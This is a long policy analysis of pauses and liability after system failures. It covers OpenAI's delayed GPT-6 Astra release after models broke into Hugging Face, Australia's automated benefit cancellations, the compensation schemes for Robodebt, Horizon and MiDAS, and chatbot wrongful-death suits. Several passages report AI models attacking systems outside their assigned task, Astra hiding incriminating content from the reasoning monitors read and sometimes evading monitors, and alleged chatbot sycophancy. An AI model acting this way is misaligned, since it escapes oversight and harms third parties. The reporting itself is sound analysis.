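The first pause came before the tests on Astra. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the pause in training included some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the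 intrusion.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

This was much less than a complete stop. It did not fulfill the promise to halt development unless the controls OpenAI introduced that month counted as the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. Still, the restrictions delayed a good deal of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of jobs were still waiting to meet the new requirements. The largest planned training run, for a future version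 of Astra, didn't restart until 28 August.

In June, on-call staff let a test continue after a security alert. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so a test that used to cost $10 million now costs about $12 million, and OpenAI will keep paying the extra cost long after the pause ends.

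### Release after 27 days

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In one test, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days.

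Only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to find and repair their own weaknesses.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, a large improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters that may catch the ones the model misses. Still, the risk from repeated attempts may be why the company didn't rely on refusals alone.

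OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident to see whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, the company added a sentence to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that finding no failures in tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

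Astra was worse than its predecessor in one respect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that Astra had mostly done this when instructed to, and that in other tests it was less likely to break security rules. Both points are fair, but monitoring was one of the main protections OpenAI had added during the delay, and the company released the model without having solved this problem.

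In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra, with its safeguards off, could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network. This finding supports the Critical rating.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework during the delay. It told reporters on 18 August that models were now reaching levels it had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then released Astra under the old version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause before it became hard to keep, while OpenAI kept its own promise on paper but wrote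 the detailed rules while already applying them.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

The Hugging Face incident best explains the first pause, which began immediately afterwards. In the months before the incident, executives had refused to slow testing when employees asked for better monitoring. OpenAI says its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, and the tests on Astra did give it a separate reason to act. But a source told Axios that the incident had begun a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

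Staff departures may also have mattered. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had recently left, along with two others who had led safety work. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, carrying on would have left OpenAI without some of the people it needed to build its next models. But Freedman is an outsider, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders made the same calculation.

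The US government did not order the delay. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration". That same week, officials had briefed companies on a plan to review new models before release, but had not settled how long a review would take or who would see the models. A company facing such a review has some reason to look careful, though not necessarily to wait four weeks.

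OpenAI was also preparing for an expected stock market listing, which could have been a reason either to release Astra or to hold it back. Investors want new products but would hardly welcome a second escape just before a share sale. There is too little evidence to say which concern mattered more.

Waiting did OpenAI relatively little harm, because it had announced no release date for Astra and so had no deadline to miss. It did take a competitive risk, because Anthropic said on 14 August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI slowed down anyway, which is evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always prevent a company from pausing alone. Customer pressure became visible only once there was a product to wait for. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Altman apologised.

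Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign. In her view, slowing down means giving developers as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, objected that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep humans in charge. OpenAI's repairs were incomplete, since it had to pause training again in September.

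### The computer that kept cancelling payments

Australia's jobseekers must search for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks to receive benefits. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these duties through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system of penalties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the rules, and Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the system works and what went wrong.

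A person who misses an appointment without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia checks whether the person can manage the tasks. Anyone it considers capable enters the "penalty zone", where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment stops altogether, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. Companies under contract to the government set most of the tasks and decide many of the demerits.

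Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties on anyone who had no reasonable excuse. On that date "must" became "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. The government had given the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

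Unlike Robodebt's designers, these officials don't seem to have noticed the legal problem at first. DEWR's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew about the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR answered that it didn't expect any processes to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

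### Ten months from the warning to the pause

DEWR already knew that the software had other faults. Its IT staff found one in April 2020 that kept people in the penalty zone for too long, and later found a second with the same effect. Together they affected 1,165 people. The department did not release repairs until August and September 2023, and those repairs caused a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

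In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter warned that it might be cancelling payments unlawfully. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on this. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, before the advice was final.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard about the risk, but thought the department knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. By continuing, DEWR had passed the risk to jobseekers instead of taking it on itself. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people wrongly lost their payments, some more than once, for a total of 985 cancellations. If these were spread evenly, about 350 came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

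The pause was also narrow. In September 2024, DEWR paused cancellations under a different section of the law, which applied to people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks. By then, 45 more people had automatically lost payments under that section since the July decision. DEWR paused penalties for people who had lost a job through their own behaviour on 5 March 2025. It paused temporary reductions the next day, although the 2022 change had covered them as well as cancellations. Other penalties continued. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Damning Ombudsman report shows government must stop Centrelink payment suspensions*, complained that officials were still suspending large numbers of payments in early 2025.

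DEWR made no announcement when it paused the cancellations in July 2024. It told the Ombudsman in late November, and the next day published a note saying that in July it had "appeared" that some cancellations might be wrong and that it had "immediately" stopped them. The note didn't mention the warning DEWR had received ten months before the pause.

### What the reviews found

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations were unlawful. Even a full payment leaves a jobseeker below the poverty line, and he said losing it automatically was likely to have a "profound, if not catastrophic" effect. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments, but on average only 16% of people using the employment service, according to his second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

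DEWR had also commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to compare the software with the department's rules. In June 2025 Deloitte found the software increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. A separate legal review examined whether officials were making decisions properly.

By December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,964 in compensation, an average of about A$1,445. The Ombudsman thought the process unfair, because people claiming for other losses had to find old records to prove how the department's mistake had affected them. The number of people harmed may be far higher. The Ombudsman cited a Guardian report of an analysis that put unlawful cancellations linked to the rule on getting back in touch at more than 300,000.

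In August 2026 the department's secretary, its most senior official, was still reporting on work to return the system to "lawful administration". DEWR restarted two parts of the system on 26 October: cancellations for failing to get back in touch within four weeks, and suspensions for refusing work. It expects to restart the rest in early 2027. It has begun inviting people to claim compensation, but its safeguards for automated decisions, which Parliament required in 2022, are still in draft.

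### What made stopping possible

The savings were too small to explain Australia's delay. If each of the 985 cancellations kept about A$1,445 from a jobseeker, the government saved roughly A$1.4 million in 27 months, or A$53,000 a month. It had budgeted for billions from Robodebt. The A$1.4 million estimate leaves out people who never reapplied and any effect the threat of a penalty had on other jobseekers, but stopping the cancellations would still have left no serious gap in the budget, which made the pause easier.

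A recent scandal also didn't guarantee a quick response. The lawyers' warning came two months after the Royal Commission published its report on Robodebt. The report made it more dangerous for officials to defend another unlawful benefit system, but it may also have made it more embarrassing to admit to one, which would have raised both C and S in the decision rule. The secretary even delayed a safeguard, the rules on automated decisions, to keep them consistent with the government's response to the report.

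The secretary had a personal reason to act because the law treats the computer's decisions as her own. That makes *a* in the decision rule high, at least formally. But the Ombudsman's timeline shows when the department learned of the risk, not when she did, so it is hard to tell whether her legal responsibility hastened the pause. OpenAI's leaders faced public criticism and the loss of colleagues, but there is no sign that anyone risked a personal penalty over Astra.

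OpenAI and DEWR differed most clearly in what they did while they were still uncertain. OpenAI had agreed in advance to start work on safeguards if a model merely seemed likely to reach a dangerous level, and it acted when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. DEWR had no such rule, so it could treat uncertainty as a reason to seek more advice. The Royal Commission had proposed that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months. DEWR's advice took about six months, although the department did act on the draft.

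| Pause | Earlier warning | Time to the pause | Known harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training, July 2026 | Employees' e-mails about weak monitoring | Months | Models had broken into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's work on Astra, August 2026 | Its own tests | Days | None from Astra |
| Australia's cancellations, July 2024 | Outside lawyers | Almost 10 months | 964 people had lost payments |
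| Australia's reductions, March 2025 | The same lawyers, on the same provision | About 18 months | Unknown |

OpenAI responded quickly to the tests on Astra but late by its own standard, because it had known for nearly 16 months that it needed to write the safeguards for a Critical model. But it was at least looking for the danger. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's rules, and the Ombudsman could not be sure that anyone had checked the software against the law. The unlawful cancellations therefore went on for 17 months before anyone warned the department, and the lawyers had come across the problem by chance.

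## Who pays when the flaw comes out: public compensation and product liability

By December 2025, Australia had paid less than A$1 million in compensation to the jobseekers whose benefits it had unlawfully cancelled. Robodebt has cost the same government more than 2,000 times as much. In the decision rule, such costs raise C, but mainly for the organisation.

### Taxpayers pay, and years later

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is refunds and unpaid debts that the government cancelled. Compensation is a much smaller part. The first class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, provided A$112 million in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

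The claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed in September 2024, using evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known. A year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which alone is more than the scheme saved. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists another A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

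About 125,000 people will share the new money, an average of A$3,800 each. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than 13 years after cabinet approved the scheme. Anyone who missed the registration deadline gets nothing from this settlement.

By the end of July 2026, Britain had paid £1,666 million to more than 13,300 Horizon claimants, an average of about £125,000 each (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). Nearly £500 million of that was paid in the previous 11 months. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that by late October the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. Running the schemes had cost £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, not counting the claimants' own lawyers (*Post Office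 Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026).

The Dutch bill is the largest, with a redress budget approaching €12 billion. At €25 million a year, the benefits department would have needed about 480 years to earn that back. The budget is so large partly because the government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, whatever the tax authority had originally demanded. With a flat sum, families don't have to prove every loss, but the total is hard to control.

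All three governments could afford to pay. The managers who ignored the warnings didn't have to find the money, and most of the ministers who did had inherited the problem. This is an example of Kornai's soft budget constraint. Criminal charges would affect individuals more directly, and British police are now concentrating on 15 suspects, according to headlines of 30 November on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

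### Fujitsu's promise without a figure

Fujitsu has accepted since January 2024 that it has a moral obligation to help pay for redress for the Horizon scandal. When its European director, Paul Patterson, gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee two years later, it had still paid nothing. He said Fujitsu would decide how much to contribute after reading the Inquiry's final report (*Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2026). Its auditors had agreed that it did not need to set money aside until there was a figure, and no minister had ever suggested one.

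Ministers have accepted this timetable. In March 2026 Lord Leong told the House of Lords that the figure would follow the Inquiry's final volume (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In June MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately" (Asian Trader, *Ministers must clear remaining claims in Horizon Shortfall Scheme* (2026)). But in July the government was still seeking a contribution (Beyond the Vote (2026)).

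Patterson had some reason to wait, because the police were investigating and new evidence kept appearing. But Fujitsu has also been able to wait without losing government work. Since May 2024 the government has extended Fujitsu contracts that will be worth about £500 million if they run to term. Patterson said that ministers had asked for the extensions and that Fujitsu didn't want to keep running Horizon. If so, the government still depends on the supplier it wants money from.

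Fujitsu's British company made a £15 million profit in its latest year, so it would need 120 years of such profits to cover a £1.8 billion bill. The committee's chair put the worldwide group's profit at £1.2–1.3 billion, which would cover the bill in about a year and a half. How much Fujitsu can pay therefore depends on which of its companies owes the money, and so far none has accepted that it legally owes any.

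### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Australian and British governments eventually agreed to pay compensation. Michigan spent years arguing that the people it had wrongly accused of fraud had no right to damages.

The state's unemployment agency introduced its computer system, MiDAS, in October 2013. When a claim didn't match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire and could then issue a fraud finding without staff reviewing the case. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong.

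State law allowed a penalty of four times the disputed benefit, so a worker accused of wrongly taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds. According to press reports, the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to about $69 million. Michigan was already collecting this money, so stopping MiDAS would have cut the state's revenue immediately, whereas Robodebt's savings were mostly a forecast.

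Claimants sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Governments in the United States are generally immune from lawsuits for damages unless they consent to be sued, and Michigan law protects state agencies from most such claims. The claimants argued that the agency had taken their property without a fair hearing, which the state constitution forbids. The agency replied that even if it had, the courts could not award damages.

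The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on the time limit in April 2019. It let the suit go ahead, but only for people whose money the state had first taken within about six months of the filing, according to the state's settlement announcement (State of Michigan, 2022). In July 2022, the court decided that people can usually claim damages from the state when an official violates their rights under the state constitution (ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*).

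The state settled that October for $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the claimants sued. The agency first estimated that MiDAS had affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), but only about 3,000 class members shared the settlement. Carr (2024) reported in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that they received more than the state had wrongly taken from them. People outside the class could get refunds if the agency reversed its findings, but not damages from this case.

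The settlement was less than a third of the rise in the penalty fund. The comparison is rough because some of those penalties came from people who had committed fraud. Even so, immunity and a short time limit kept the payout low for a system with a 93% error rate.

The state didn't concede after a change of leadership, either. Dana Nessel had called the agency's conduct "egregious" while campaigning for attorney general in 2018. Once elected, she took the state's case to the Supreme Court, according to Michigan Public (2022). She was not to blame for MiDAS, but her office had the job of defending the state's money.

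### What a claimant must prove against a company

A company can't plead government immunity. Someone suing it under American product liability law must usually prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A design may be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o within days of releasing the update that made it flatter users, so a claimant could argue that a safer design had been available.

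Many American states apply strict liability, which holds a maker responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. In a negligence claim, the claimant must instead show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. An earlier warning can then be decisive, because a company that had a tester's report in its files will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

A warning can also multiply the damages a company owes. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California case, concerned the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness before it sold the car. A badly burned boy received about $2.5 million in compensation, and the court upheld another $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, down from the jury's figure of $125 million.

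Californian companies can benefit from deniability much as ministers do. A company pays punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or senior manager took part in it, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. If a warning never gets past junior staff, the company may owe compensation but not punitive damages. The two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives about weak monitoring, so their e-mails would be unusually valuable evidence if anyone injured by that weakness sued.

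### Two families and a crowded courtroom

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

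In January 2026, all the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Garcia's case took 15 months, compared with more than eight years in Michigan. But no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused Sewell's death, so the next family to sue will have to prove both.

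Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son Adam, 16, killed himself. They say ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". The *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, blames the design, arguing that a humanlike manner and a high level of sycophancy create a dangerous closeness with users.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It has also argued that he misused the product and that its terms limit its liability (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

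Causation will be hard to prove because nobody can know what would have happened to Adam without the chatbot. The 100 messages could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI had built in some protection, but also that its software could detect the danger repeatedly while the conversations continued. They don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the conversations.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts to proceed together, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate case about two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October, in the same week that eight state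 attorneys general filed their own (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Some claimants weren't users. A woman suing in Florida says ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

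### Europe's new rules on defective software

Product liability claims will soon be easier to bring in the European Union. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data they don't use professionally.

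The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The maker may then try to disprove the defect or link.

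Makers still have several defences. They can show that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product, though this defence doesn't apply if the defect came from software or an update under their control. They can also show that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. In countries that allow it, they can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

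That last defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a maker gains nothing by keeping its managers ignorant. A written warning from the maker's own testers would normally defeat the defence, because it proves that the flaw was discoverable.

The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, even under European law. It compensates only individuals, and OpenAI never put the prototype that did most of the damage on the market. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, has the clause that comes closest to covering such an incident. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then presumably claim compensation without having bought anything from OpenAI.

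### Fining a company for breaking its own rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows penalties even when no one has been injured. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The first dispute began within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which this one couldn't. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s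 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company also called its own wording ambiguous and had no definitive test of such independence.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Whoever is right, a company shouldn't benefit from writing an unclear promise and interpreting it in its own favour after the release.

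The fines are also small. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Because the law punishes broken promises, a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, complained that the law requires very little, since companies may choose their own plan and change it when they need to. SB 53 probably does more by making the promises public than by fining companies for breaking them.

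### Harm too large to pay for

A deeper weakness of liability is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. If it might cause harm greater than its assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause either of two accidents, and could prevent each of them for $0.3 billion.

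| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 10% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Average harm to others | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Most the company could pay | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Company's average liability | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |

The company will spend $0.3 billion to prevent the ordinary accident, because its average liability for that accident is $0.5 billion. It won't spend the same amount to prevent the catastrophe, for which its average liability is only $0.1 billion, even though the catastrophe does ten times as much harm on average. If the catastrophe's possible harm rose to $5 trillion, the company's calculation wouldn't change.

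The richest AI developers could lose a lot of money before reaching this limit. SB 53 counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, and Anthropic had more than 100 times that amount in cash when it filed to go public. It could compensate the families in any of the chatbot cases. Smaller developers reach the limit sooner, and subsidiaries may too, as Fujitsu's British company shows. No developer could pay for a disaster on the scale Anthropic described to its investors.

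A government can usually pay compensation because it can tax and borrow, but an individual official is far less able to pay damages than any company. Nobody at the Dutch tax authority could have covered €12 billion, so making officials personally liable would have recovered almost none of it. The threat of losing their career or facing a criminal trial therefore has to be the main deterrent for officials.

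### Insurance, regulation and near misses

One answer is to require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers offer lower premiums for safer behaviour. Few companies would buy enough cover voluntarily. In the example, a policy covering the whole catastrophe would cost at least $5 billion but save the company only $0.1 billion in liability on average.

Compulsory insurance would solve that problem only if insurers could judge how careful a developer is. If they couldn't, every developer would pay the same premium and gain nothing by improving. Insurers also have very little experience of AI disasters on which to base their prices and, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus, couldn't cover the worst of them. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. It requires plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but it also caps their total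 liability, and Congress decides who pays for anything beyond the cap.

Regulation can act before harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the damage or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when the company understands the risk much better than a regulator does. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a reason to combine regulation with liability and to give outside evaluators enough access to reduce the company's knowledge advantage.

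In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a small accident could easily have become one too large for the developer to pay for, a court would add damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. The Hugging Face intrusion, which did limited damage, is the sort of event he has in mind. The developer would be charged while it could still pay. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the punitive damages ten times too high.

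### Warnings that nobody writes down

If a written warning can turn an ordinary claim into one for punitive damages, managers may prefer not to have warnings in writing. In 2008, General Motors gave its staff a presentation that discouraged words such as "defect" in reports and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. The presentation came to light in 2014, when American regulators fined the company for reporting a deadly ignition fault too late. Public bodies can also avoid written evidence of flaws, even when they don't face the same lawsuits, as with Robodebt's pilot results and the Post Office's records of Horizon's defects.

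A written warning can hurt a company in court, mainly under rules that penalize it for having known about a flaw. Under strict liability, a company pays for a defect whether or not anyone noticed it, so finding the defect early saves money. A dated warning can even help the company's defense if the next document shows that the company promptly fixed the problem.

Lawmakers can also make it expensive to stay silent about a flaw. The European directive presumes a product is defective when its maker withholds evidence, though that works only if somebody recorded the evidence. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks. Australia's new deadline for finishing draft legal advice also makes a warning harder to suppress.

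## What studies of public ownership, competition and races show

The failures described so far became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show whether public bodies generally behave worse than companies. Some researchers have compared the two across thousands of facilities, most of which never made the news. They counted broken rules, accidents and dubious test results, which are only indirect evidence of how an organisation treats a warning.

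### Public power plants, hospitals and waterworks

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how well government and private facilities obey American environmental law, which applies to both. The study examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The study controlled for facility size, local poverty and unemployment, the state, the year and the facility's recent record.

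| Violation | Average for all facilities | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules in a year | 11% of facilities | 1 percentage point more likely |
| Serious, often persistent, breach of clean air rules | 5% of facilities | 1 percentage point more likely |
| Unsafe or wrongly treated water | 0.15 violations a year | 0.02 more |
| Failure to test water or report the results | 0.69 violations a year | 0.18 more |

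These differences are modest, although one percentage point is a fifth of the average for serious clean air breaches. The last row is probably the best guide to management, because a utility's staff decide whether to take the samples, whereas its water may be unsafe because its river is dirty. A utility that skips its samples also avoids learning that the water is contaminated, which keeps *p* low in the decision rule because no warning is ever produced.

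Regulators were also easier on public facilities. A public power plant or hospital that broke clean air rules was about 20% less likely to be fined than a private one. Two other measures of punishment also showed lighter treatment of public facilities, but those differences could easily have been due to chance. The clean air result weakened when the comparison included every type of large facility, perhaps because a city incinerator and a private aluminium smelter have too little in common.

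Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to politics. A public manager who needs money for repairs has to persuade politicians to approve higher charges or more spending, whereas a company can often pass the cost on to its customers. That raises S for the public manager. C is lower because a fine on a public agency falls on the public the regulator is trying to protect, and regulators cannot close the US Navy for polluting. Agencies can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of disputes with officials and in court over its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption through legislation.

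The study doesn't measure these motives directly. Public hospitals may also have harder jobs because they often treat people whom nobody else will, and the adjustments for local poverty may not fully account for this. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also work.

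### Nuclear reactors in a competitive market

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would spend less on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at nuclear reactors after they were sold. She compared the change at these reactors with the change at those that weren't sold. If unsafe events fell by five at the sold reactors and by three at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a drop of only two, because a drop of three would probably have happened anyway. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious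 enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These reactors were also producing considerably more electricity, so the owners hadn't improved safety by running them less.

In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners were more careful because shutdowns had become more expensive. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so in a competitive market the owner lost a large profit each day it was shut down for repairs. The old utilities had less to lose from a shutdown because their costs were covered.

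This explanation depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Hausman also notes that the owners' liability for a catastrophe is limited, that nobody can directly measure the risk of one, and that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs.

The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the feared decline in safety didn't appear in the figures.

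The reactor sales also didn't test public ownership, because most of the sellers were already private. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes them as regulated utilities owned by investors. The study therefore shows what may happen when companies that already seek a profit begin to compete.

### Customers who want the rules broken

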